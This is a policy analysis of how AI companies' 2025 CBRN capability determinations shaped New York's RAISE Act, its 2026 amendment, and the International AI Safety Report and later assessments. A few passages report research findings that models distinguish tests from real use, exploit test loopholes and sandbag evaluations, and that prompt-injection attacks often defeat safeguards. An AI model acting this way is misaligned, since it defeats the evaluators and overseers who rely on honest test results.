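The RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development and testing. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty or for an injunction, a court order that could stop a release.

The bill did not define "unreasonable", so developers would have had to guess how a court would interpret it, with little in the text to guide them. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the word meant. That is somewhat overstated, because a court would have had the final say.

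A capability determination would have been evidence in such a case but would not have settled it. Suppose the ban had applied to Opus 4, and the model's training was large and expensive enough for the law to cover it. Anthropic's determination concerned what the model might enable someone with a basic science background to do, while the ban concerned the risk of releasing the model, which also depends on its safeguards. Anthropic's inability to rule out the capability would not have made the release illegal, but the case would then have depended on how well the ASL-3 filters and security worked. The bill separately required "appropriate safeguards" against the same risk, so a company that announced a similar finding and added no protection would have had serious difficulty showing that it complied.

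Lawyers would also have struggled to infer the risk of critical harm from the test results. None of the 2025 determinations gives the probability of an attack that injures or kills 100 people. Anthropic measured the quality of written plans. The state could have cited the 2.53-fold uplift, and Anthropic could have cited the critical errors in every plan. Google DeepMind's unpublished expert estimates for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were closer to what a court would need, because they concerned an attacker's chance of success.

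The bill limited a developer's responsibility for harm caused by other people, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols.

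A precautionary determination would have helped the state only a little with foreseeability, since a company that can't rule out misuse has not conceded that misuse is probable. It would have helped more with prevention, including in cases against other companies. Once Anthropic had released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, a competitor with a similar model would have struggled to argue that such safeguards were impractical. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 gives one company's decision comparable force against another company.

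The determination would have mattered even more for a model with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not have cited filters on its own servers, so its defence would have depended almost entirely on its finding that the model was below High. Its tests of retrained versions would have helped, because the protocol had to cover modified models.

The ban would also have applied regardless of how a company classified its model. A developer's decision that its model is only close to a threshold can spare it obligations under SB 53, but under the ban that decision would have been just one piece of evidence, which the state could have disputed.

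### From the June text to the 2026 amendment

The bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December. In her approval memo, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing a replacement almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators then won back some stronger provisions.

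Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, and legislators agreed to make her changes the following year, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). The text she signed was therefore the one passed in June. Some summaries from the time mix the versions. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the law's requirements, but the sponsors had removed the audit and whistleblower protections before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

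A second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), made the changes by repealing and replacing the June provisions. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records that the Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
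| Covered developers | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 operations |
| Harm | Critical harm: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Required document | Safety and security protocol, with no mention of thresholds | Frontier AI framework, including the developer's own thresholds |
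| Release of a dangerous model | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Test results | Developer keeps records | Developer publishes summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
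| Date of effect | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

On a literal reading, the ban took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed the law and eight days before she signed the amendment that postponed it. Eight days was too short for the ban to have any practical effect.

The amendment removed the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards, and the provision for injunctions. A developer's determination now has much the same legal effect as in California, and the Attorney General can no longer argue that a release was too dangerous if the company's framework allowed it.

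In other respects, the amendment defines the role of determinations more clearly. Like SB 53, it requires developers to define thresholds and publish summaries of their assessment results, even inconclusive ones. An inconclusive result could have carried more weight in court under the June bill, but the public might never have learned of it.

The sponsors' statement at the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), stresses where New York's law goes further than California's, including its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. But the amendment also narrowed which incidents developers have to report, so the deadline applies to fewer of them. The June bill covered any autonomous behaviour that a user had not requested, or any critical failure of controls, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk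 of critical harm. The amendment replaced this with California's narrower list. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell short of California's reporting threshold, according to a state official, but would have had a better chance of qualifying under the June wording.

### Determinations in the bill's record

The final version of the June bill appeared 18 days after Anthropic activated ASL-3. It mentions neither Opus 4 nor any company's capability level, and it has no rule for when tests can't rule out a capability. Under the definitions used here, the drafters ignored the Opus 4 determination, and the other three determinations were unavailable.

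The bill's earlier wording gives no sign that developers' capability determinations had an unacknowledged influence either. The definition of critical harm in the New York State Senate's March text already included CBRN weapons and the same casualty figure. The sponsors then narrowed the definition. For example, the March text covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention, but the June text covered only those committed with no meaningful human intervention.

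Gounardes used a company's finding to promote the bill. His release on the day it passed quotes OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning about o3 and o4-mini, models the company had not classified as High. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was more recent and would have made the point better, because Anthropic had added safeguards. The release also quotes the first International AI Safety Report on the risk of biological attacks.

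The sponsors' statements became less specific as more determinations came out. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), released on 31 July, the two sponsors cited a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". They did not mention that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent as High in biology two weeks earlier. By 21 August, all four determinations were public. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, released that day, Gounardes (2025) instead cited companies' decisions to sign the EU Code as proof that they could comply with RAISE. The background to that release links to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which discusses Opus 4, but quotes only the report's warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance might not last. The signing statement in December names no determination either.

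In the parts of her memo that the law firms quote, Hochul's reasons for wanting changes concern clarity, standardised frameworks, incident reports and the new office, and she does not refer to any model.

The amendment's drafters ignored the four determinations, although all were available by then. They did mirror the framework format in full this time, and came close to naming its source. One of the amendment's findings states that major developers had already established frontier AI frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers disclosed enough. Another expresses concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Three developers had announced in 2025 that they could not rule out such capabilities in their own models, and the drafters could have included this in the findings.

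### Industry positions

Trade groups led much of the public opposition. The letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, signed by groups including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, argued that the bill would endanger New York's leading position in technology. A Chamber of Progress representative called it an eviction notice for the state's 9,000 AI startups. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, replied that none of those startups would have to do anything. He favors this kind of regulation and writes scathingly, but the $100 million threshold largely supports his claim. Bores told TechCrunch, in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, that resistance from Silicon Valley was significant and unsurprising.

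The rewrite gained support from at least part of the industry. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, welcomed the alignment with California on the day Hochul signed. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and then override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). RAISE no longer contained the deployment ban by then, so OpenAI's proposal does not show that it would have accepted the June bill.

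### Preparations in 2026

The new supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that developers have until 1 January to register. The law requires them to give their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models' capability levels. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

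DIGIT can make rules to implement the law, a power that SB 53 gave no California agency. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. It could probably require every developer to report, in a standard form, which of the developer's own thresholds each model has reached. It would have much more trouble setting a level at which developers must hold a model back, because the amended law contains no such duty for a rule to implement.

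Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Requiring one would go well beyond reporting, so she would probably need the legislature to change the law again.

DIGIT may also share developers' confidential reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing so through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then see summaries that the public can't obtain, covering companies' risk assessments for models in internal use.

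None of these steps, as reported, refers to ASL-3, High or Google DeepMind's critical levels. The closest thing to official guidance prompted by what models can do is separate from RAISE and is for banks and insurers. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator told these companies that the launch of a powerful new model could be reason enough to update their cybersecurity risk assessments.

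## The International AI Safety Report: two updates and the 2026 edition

Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the International AI Safety Report names individual capability determinations. Two short updates to the report came out in October and November 2025, and a second full edition followed in February 2026. All four positive CBRN determinations were public before the first update. All three texts cite them, but only some passages name the models and levels. The summaries that officials are most likely to read reduce the four determinations to one sentence about biological weapons.

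### Writers, reviewers and mandate

Leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned the Report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers jointly had full discretion over its content. The writers included Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

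Outside experts read early drafts. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then comments on a consolidated draft, but gives only technical feedback. The edition lists China, India and Japan among these countries, but not the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

The 2026 edition's reviewers also included companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose determinations it describes, and Deloitte, which had graded the plans in Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial. The writers considered the reviewers' comments and used them where they thought it appropriate. Company review makes factual errors about the companies' own decisions less likely. It also gave the companies an opportunity to ask for gentler wording, though nothing published shows whether any did.

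The Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes what companies decided and how strong the evidence is, and leaves governments to choose a response.

### The First Key Update

Bengio introduced Key Updates because he thought the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. The first came out on 15 October 2025, ten weeks after GPT-5. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, go through the determinations company by company:

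- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It could not establish that the model had crossed the thresholds that require them, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had.
- OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 with its safeguards for High capability. It could not rule out that they might help novices create biological weapons, though it lacked definitive evidence that they could.
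- Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra mitigations after deciding that the model's technical knowledge about CBRN risks counted as an early warning sign.

According to a footnote, ASL-3 and High both involve tighter security and measures against misuse. With this explanation, readers who had never seen a company framework could follow what each company had done.

The Update's account is accurate, but it leaves out some of the companies' own qualifications, such as that Anthropic called its step provisional and that OpenAI said the High label for GPT-5 was mainly about readiness. Most seriously, it does not explain that Google DeepMind's early warning comes before a critical level, or that the company had left open whether Deep Think had reached that level.

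The International AI Safety Report also presents the safeguards as a response to improved capabilities. That description fits Opus 4, but it fits GPT-5 less well because GPT-5 was about as capable in biology as o3, which did not have the High label.

The press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025), summarized all this in one sentence. It stated that "multiple major AI developers" had added safety measures because they could not "definitively rule out" that their models could assist in the development of CBRN "risks", presumably meaning weapons. The sentence does not name the companies, models or levels, or distinguish OpenAI's determinations, which concerned biology and chemistry, from the other two companies' CBRN thresholds.

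### The Second Key Update

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. Its introduction mentions the determinations to explain why this work had become more important. It reports that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because internal testing could not rule out that people could misuse the models to help create biological weapons. A footnote names them as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The passage doesn't name a model or a level.

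The International AI Safety Report combines Anthropic's ASL-3, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's early warning alert into one statement about biological weapons. The statement is closest to what OpenAI announced. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a company that can't rule out that its model helps with CBRN weapons in general hasn't necessarily said which kind it is worried about. The simplification is still defensible, because much of the evidence Anthropic published was about biology, but it doesn't mean that the three companies measured the same ability and got the same result.

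The passage gives the determinations as the reason for asking whether safeguards work, and the update's evidence on that question is discouraging. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model instructions designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate developers report for these attacks had been falling, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. These figures don't measure how well the ASL-3 filters or OpenAI's biological safeguards resist someone seeking help with a weapon, but they suggest that a company's announcement of extra safeguards isn't enough to show that the safeguards work.

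### Box 2.2 of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition brings back the detail. Box 2.2, in the section on biological and chemical risks, has a paragraph on each company's framework and what the company decided under it, and covers all four models.

For Opus 4, the box says that testing had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but that Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. For OpenAI's two models, it uses the company's own words to say that OpenAI took a "precautionary approach" and did not have "definitive evidence". It defines High only in general terms, as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and omits the more useful biological definition, which refers to novices. For Deep Think, it reports that the model was Google DeepMind's first to trigger an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk. Google DeepMind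 had attached the alert to a CBRN level, but the box omits that the company had not decided whether Deep Think had reached that level.

The 2026 edition discusses the subject in at least six other places, including the list of key developments at the front, the executive summary and the introduction. The sentence in the main text of the biological section about companies that could not rule out that their models could help novices also cites the source used elsewhere in the edition for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model. The box does not mention that model, so its list of four was already incomplete.

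The best short version is in the chapter on risk management, which states that several developers had announced either that a model triggered an early warning alert or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the model had crossed a threshold. This is barely longer than the sentence in the key developments, and it separates Google DeepMind's alert from the other companies' decisions. Unfortunately, it comes more than a hundred pages into the edition.

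### How the wording changed

The last document in the chain is *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release issued by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report on 3 February. The table lists it alongside the companies' documents and the earlier versions.

| Text | Who is named | Weapons | Whom a model might help | Remaining hedge |
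|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents, May to August 2025 | Each company's own model and level | CBRN (Anthropic, Google DeepMind); biological and chemical (OpenAI) | People with a basic science background (Anthropic); novices (OpenAI); actors with few resources (Google DeepMind) | The company has not established whether the model is at the level |
| First Key Update, main text | Four models, with ASL-3, High and an early warning | CBRN (Anthropic, Google DeepMind); biological (OpenAI) | Novices, for OpenAI only | Could not rule it out (Anthropic, OpenAI); early warning (Google DeepMind) |
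| First Key Update, highlights | "Multiple leading developers" | CBRN | Not stated | "Precautionary measure" |
| First press release | "Multiple major AI developers" | CBRN | Not stated | Could not "definitively rule out" |
| Second Key Update, introduction | Three developers, in a footnote | Biological | Not stated | Testing "could not rule out" |
| 2026 edition, Box 2.2 | Four models, with their levels or alert | CBRN (Anthropic); chemical and biological (Google DeepMind) | Not stated | No definitive evidence (Anthropic, OpenAI); early warning (Google DeepMind) |
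| 2026 edition, key developments | "Multiple AI companies" | Biological | Novices | Testing "could not rule out" |
| 2026 edition, executive summary | "Multiple developers" | Biological and chemical | Novices | Developers "could not exclude" |
| 2026 press release | "Multiple AI companies" | Biological | Novices | Testing "could not rule out" |

Every version keeps the most important hedge, in that none claims that any of the models could help someone make a weapon, a mistake Fortune made about ChatGPT agent the day after its launch. Even the shortest summaries make clear that the companies acted without proof. The highlights of the First Key Update are the least clear about this, because they call the safeguards precautionary without explaining what the companies were unsure about.

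The First Key Update mentions novices only when describing OpenAI's determinations, but the February 2026 edition mentions them when describing every company's. Anthropic's definition refers to someone with a basic science education, who is arguably still a novice at making weapons. But Google DeepMind's definition refers to actors with few resources, who could include a trained virologist without money. The 2026 edition says that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly enables people with little knowledge or makes those who already have expertise more efficient, yet its summary sentence presents the companies as having worried only about the first group.

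The subject of the claim also changes. In Box 2.2, Anthropic could not rule something out, while in the key developments and the 2026 press release, "testing" could not. Using "testing" as the subject makes a judgement sound more like a measurement, although Anthropic had to weigh mixed scores for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

The shorter versions do limited harm within the edition because readers can find most of the precise position in Box 2.2. The press releases could do more harm, since journalists and officials may read nothing else.

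### Reports without a verdict

The two updates and Box 2.2 describe the companies' determinations without saying whether they were right. They report what developers "announced" or "noted", or how they "treated" a model. They do not evaluate, for example, whether OpenAI had good grounds for putting GPT-5 at High after leaving o3 below that level, or whether Anthropic's tests were strong enough to support its conclusion.

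Bengio and colleagues open the entry in the key developments by saying that advances in AI's scientific capabilities have heightened concerns about biological weapons, and they give the companies' decisions as their only example. They thus accept the determinations as evidence that serious people hold this worry, which is weaker than accepting that the worry is correct.

The reports leave open how large the underlying risk is. The First Key Update describes the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons as limited and contested. The 2026 edition says that how much AI adds to the overall risk is substantially uncertain, and that some experts think novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complicated procedures. This is consistent with the companies' own statements that they were uncertain. The same barriers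 could be cited to argue that the companies' determinations were too cautious, but none of the reports makes that argument.

The biological section also describes dangers from AI tools built specifically for biology. The determinations don't cover these tools, because ASL-3 and High apply to a company's general-purpose models. In one survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

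### The missing negative determinations

The companies also decided in 2025 that some models had not reached certain levels. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even after retraining it to be harmful. Google DeepMind judged Deep Think below both critical levels in cybersecurity.

The First Key Update reports none of these decisions. The 2026 edition also omits them from its sections on biological and chemical risks and on risk management practices, where the positive determinations appear. The key information for the biological section says that major developers released "(some)" recent models with heightened safeguards, and the bracketed word is the nearest thing to an acknowledgement of these decisions.

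The 2026 edition's table of company frameworks describes ASL-4 and above as future classifications that Anthropic has "not yet defined". But Anthropic had said what help with CBRN weapons would require ASL-4, and had concluded that Opus 4 could not give it. The table does not mention this negative finding.

A summary of new precautions concentrates on the models that received them, so governments hear about the companies' cautious decisions and not about the ones in which a mistake would be more dangerous. If OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss-120b, anyone can download a dangerous model that nobody can recall, whereas a mistake about Opus 4 would mean that Anthropic ran some unnecessary filters.

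The edition also gives a good reason to scrutinize negative findings. One of the key developments it lists is that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Its risk management chapter adds that models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. These problems undermine a finding that a model is below a threshold much more than a finding that a company can't rule out the capability. There is no sign that they affected OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, but readers who don't know about OpenAI's determination can't ask whether they did.

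### The evidence behind the determinations

The Report covers the evidence for determinations less thoroughly than the determinations themselves. The First Key Update cites Anthropic's document on Opus 4 several times but does not describe the planning trial. The 2026 edition describes the trial in one sentence of the main text, reporting that AI models without safeguards provided substantial assistance with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, compared with internet access alone.

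That sentence mentions neither Anthropic nor Opus 4. It calls the trial a "real-world uplift study", although the participants only wrote plans. It also omits that every plan contained critical errors and that the measured uplift was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. "Substantial" fairly describes the difference between the groups, but without those facts, a reader might wonder why Anthropic claimed only that it couldn't rule the capability out.

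The writers contrast the trial with earlier uplift studies, which had found little or no effect, and note the small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants in "these studies". The phrase seems to refer to the earlier work, but the criticism of sample size applies equally to Anthropic's trial. At the end of the section, they say that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped pay for another study of how much AI helps novices, but had not published the results.

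A separate box explains why evidence of this kind is scarce. Researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons, or who publish what they find, may break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly data about other states. According to the edition, the size of the risk is therefore unclear.

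The main chart of biological capabilities shows the best AI score on several benchmarks as a percentage of the experts' score. On a range of them, the leading models match or beat the experts. All four of the chart's sources come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two are the same company documents that Box 2.2 cites for the determinations about GPT-5 and Opus 4, so the chart is not an independent check on the companies' conclusions. The edition also cites the virology study of o3 that the California Report cited, and does not mark it as an industry source. That study is a better candidate for an independent check, but it did not cover any of the four models in the box.

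The First Key Update marks a source with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if at least half of a preprint's authors work for one. Every citation in Box 2.2 has an asterisk, so a reader can see at a glance that the whole box relies on the companies' own accounts. The asterisk can't show whether anyone outside the company checked a result, and company documents differ a good deal in this respect. OpenAI's included tests by SecureBio, while Google DeepMind withheld its threat models.

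The Second Key Update includes the statement that three developers' testing could not rule out help with biological weapons. It cites the First Key Update for this statement, which has no asterisk because it isn't a company publication. It cites the companies' own documents, which have asterisks, only after the next sentence, as sources for the safeguards. As a result, a claim that began in three companies' own publications looks like a finding of the Report. This is probably an accident of ordinary citation practice, but it can make a company's view of its own product seem independently established.

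### Company frameworks and the decisions nobody checks

The Report covers the framework format in much more depth than the individual determinations. The Second Key Update says at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than double the number at the start of 2025. The 2026 edition says 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and its Table 3.5 lists, for each of 12 frameworks, the risks it covers, its levels and what the company promises to do at each level.

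The levels in the table have little in common. At OpenAI, "High" means that a model needs stronger safeguards and security controls, while at Meta it means that the company will not release the model, so an official reading that a model is "High" would need to know which company's scale was used. NVIDIA gives models a risk score from 1 to 5, and the highest score requires a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. xAI defines its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, while Cohere judges the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where customers use the model.

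Bengio and colleagues describe the promises in these frameworks as if-then commitments. In their example, if a company finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create CBRN weapons, it strengthens security, deployment controls and monitoring. None of the 2025 determinations quite fits this pattern, because no company found that the condition was true. Companies applied safeguards because they were unsure whether it was true, and Bengio and colleagues describe these cases separately, right after the example. Governments that want to copy the format would have to decide whether to copy the rule for uncertain cases as well.

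The edition is cautious about whether frameworks work. Companies often set the level of risk they will tolerate implicitly, through their policies and practices, and their frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic had numerical capability thresholds for its virology tasks and for uplift, but it did not publish the probability of a successful attack that it was prepared to accept. The edition also notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are new and there are no standard external audits.

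India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host the next international AI summit, was more positive. In a foreword to the edition, he lists capability thresholds and if-then commitments among the practical approaches it highlights for reducing "high-impact failures", but he mentions no company's determination.

In the passage on risk mitigation, Bengio and colleagues make their most significant point for the determinations, that "no established mechanism currently exists for validating risk acceptance decisions" that developers make before release. A developer accepts risk when it decides that the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, is low enough to release the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made such a decision for the models in Box 2.2. They consulted outside testers and experts, but none of those people were responsible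 for confirming that the company's final decision was sound.

The 2026 edition does not connect this sentence to the box, which is in another chapter, and would be more useful if it did. From the two passages together, a government would learn that three companies could not rule out a role for their models in making weapons and decided that their safeguards made release acceptable, and that nobody had an established process to confirm that decision. Nobody had one to confirm the negative determinations either, where the companies relied on the absence of the capability rather than on safeguards.

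The EU Code has only partly changed this. Officials can examine its Model Reports, but any review is likely to come after the model's release.

### Later assessments in 2026

No Key Update appears to have followed the 2026 edition by early December. That edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex. Other international bodies have since published assessments that could have used both the 2025 determinations and the newer ones.

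The closest successor to Bengio's International AI Safety Report is the work of a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In a 1 July 2026 release, the United Nations (2026) called the panel's first publication the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Like the International AI Safety Report, it is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

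The opening chapter of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the world needs independent assessments of AI. One is that leading developers "have begun restricting deployment of models that exceed internally defined risk thresholds", but without standardised evaluation or external verification. The sentence doesn't name a company, model or level.

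The panel's statement would be wrong on two counts if it described the four CBRN determinations, because the companies had not established that any of the models exceeded a threshold, and they released all four with safeguards. The panel may well have meant other cases, such as later decisions to limit who could use a model. But a reader who knew only the 2025 announcements would probably think the statement referred to them and conclude that the companies had found the dangerous capability. The statement omits the hedge that every version of Bengio's earlier reports included.

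The United Nations panel goes further than the 2026 edition on verification. It says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legally required disclosures. It concludes that without rigorous independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* web page, the panel will also publish briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The briefs or the annual report could cover the determinations in more detail.

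The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published the same month, is more a research agenda than an assessment of models. It grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the executive summary, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that AI's capabilities for biochemical misuse have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, and that companies are distributing these capabilities with safeguards people can consistently get around. They do not mention there that companies had been unable to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and they go directly from benchmark scores to the need for research, with less hedging than the companies had used.

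Some of the priorities nevertheless resemble what the companies did. One is to pair uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which would address the lack of an agreed limit for judging results like those of Anthropic's trial. Another is to test models before open release for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss-120b. The Consensus presents this practice as something researchers still need to develop, and does not credit OpenAI in its summary of the priorities.

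In November 2026, a committee of the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, published another assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Its contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from universities in several countries, but none came from the three developers that made the 2025 determinations. The executive summary recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. This recommendation mirrors the central idea of the framework format, but the summary doesn't attribute it to any company or cite any determination. The summary also calls for coordinated checks on whether companies carry out their safety commitments.

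## Explanations for the difference between laws and scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report described all four positive CBRN determinations of 2025 within ten weeks of the last one. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act named none of them, though each includes all or part of the framework format. Drafters don't put product names in laws, which explains much of the difference. It doesn't explain why sponsors and staff also mostly left the determinations out of the legislative records, where they could name any product.

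### Timing

The EU Code and New York's June 2025 bill were final before OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their capability determinations for ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5, so timing fully explains why neither text reflects them.

Lateness is a weaker explanation for Claude Opus 4. New York's sponsors had 18 days between the activation of ASL-3 and their final text, and the EU drafters had seven weeks. California's working group added Opus 4 to its report in 26 days and published that report three weeks before the Code came out. The working group had an easier job, since a sentence in an introduction needs far less negotiation than a new duty for companies. Lateness may therefore explain why nobody based a rule on Opus 4 that summer, but it doesn't show that anyone would have done so with more time.

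Timing cannot explain the difference for SB 53, because all four determinations were public before California's legislature held its final vote. It cannot explain the difference for New York's amended law either, which Governor Hochul signed more than seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5. But the amendment isn't an independent case, because Hochul had opened negotiations with a near-copy of SB 53, so New York's legislators would have had to add whatever California had left out. With so few cases, and one of them largely copied from another, none of these explanations can be tested rigorously.

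### The generality of law

A statute that named Opus 4 would have looked dated within months, and legislators generally want rules that treat all companies alike. This explanation fits every legal text, and it means there was no reason to expect SB 53 to mention "ASL-3".

However, drafters can base a general rule on a specific case without naming it. For example, a duty to add safeguards whenever tests can't rule out a CBRN capability would be as general as anything in SB 53, but neither state wrote one.

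The need for laws to be general also doesn't apply to committee analyses, press releases and letters of support. The California Assembly's analyst and New York's Senator Gounardes both named products but cited other findings.

A more likely explanation is that supporters of SB 53 had little need for the determinations. The law requires large developers to publish their assessment results whatever they are, so a legislator could vote for it without believing that any existing model was dangerous. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases needed more evidence to justify it, and its sponsor did look to company warnings, although he missed the most useful one. This contrast is weak evidence, but the explanation is consistent with the record.

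### Scales, caution and confidentiality

ASL-3, High and an early warning alert are not points on one scale, so a legislature could not have copied them into law as a single threshold. This helps explain why California, and later New York, let each developer define its own thresholds, but not why drafters and their staff left the determinations out altogether. The International AI Safety Report dealt with the same mismatch by describing each company's decision separately. And when New York passed its bill in June 2025, there was only one positive CBRN determination, so nobody had to reconcile it with another.

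A more interesting possible explanation is that the determinations were precautionary. A legal duty usually depends on a fact that someone can prove, and it is hard to base one on "we could not rule it out". For instance, the disclosure rule in the July version of SB 53 fitted Opus 4 poorly.

Uncertainty was probably not the main obstacle for legislators, because they did not use the companies' negative determinations about ASL-4 or gpt-oss-120b, which should have been easier to use. The March 2025 draft of the EU Code also showed that rule-makers have ways to handle uncertainty. The scientific assessments, by contrast, included the precautionary determinations but left out the negative ones.

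The companies announced all four determinations publicly, so confidentiality can't explain why anyone overlooked them. It could explain some reluctance to rely on them. Google DeepMind withheld its threat models, so a legislator could not have checked its reasoning about Deep Think. This explanation doesn't apply to Opus 4, because Anthropic published the scores from its bioweapon-planning trial in the model's system card.

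Company staff may also have discussed their findings with drafters in confidence, and those conversations might have influenced a provision without leaving any trace in it. The public texts are therefore good evidence of the influence they acknowledge, but they can't reliably show that there was no other influence.

### Political bargaining and lobbying

Bargaining removed independent audits from California's bill and a deployment ban from New York's, which reduced the possible consequences of a developer's capability determination. But bargaining can't explain why the laws don't mention these determinations, because the earlier, stronger versions didn't mention them either.

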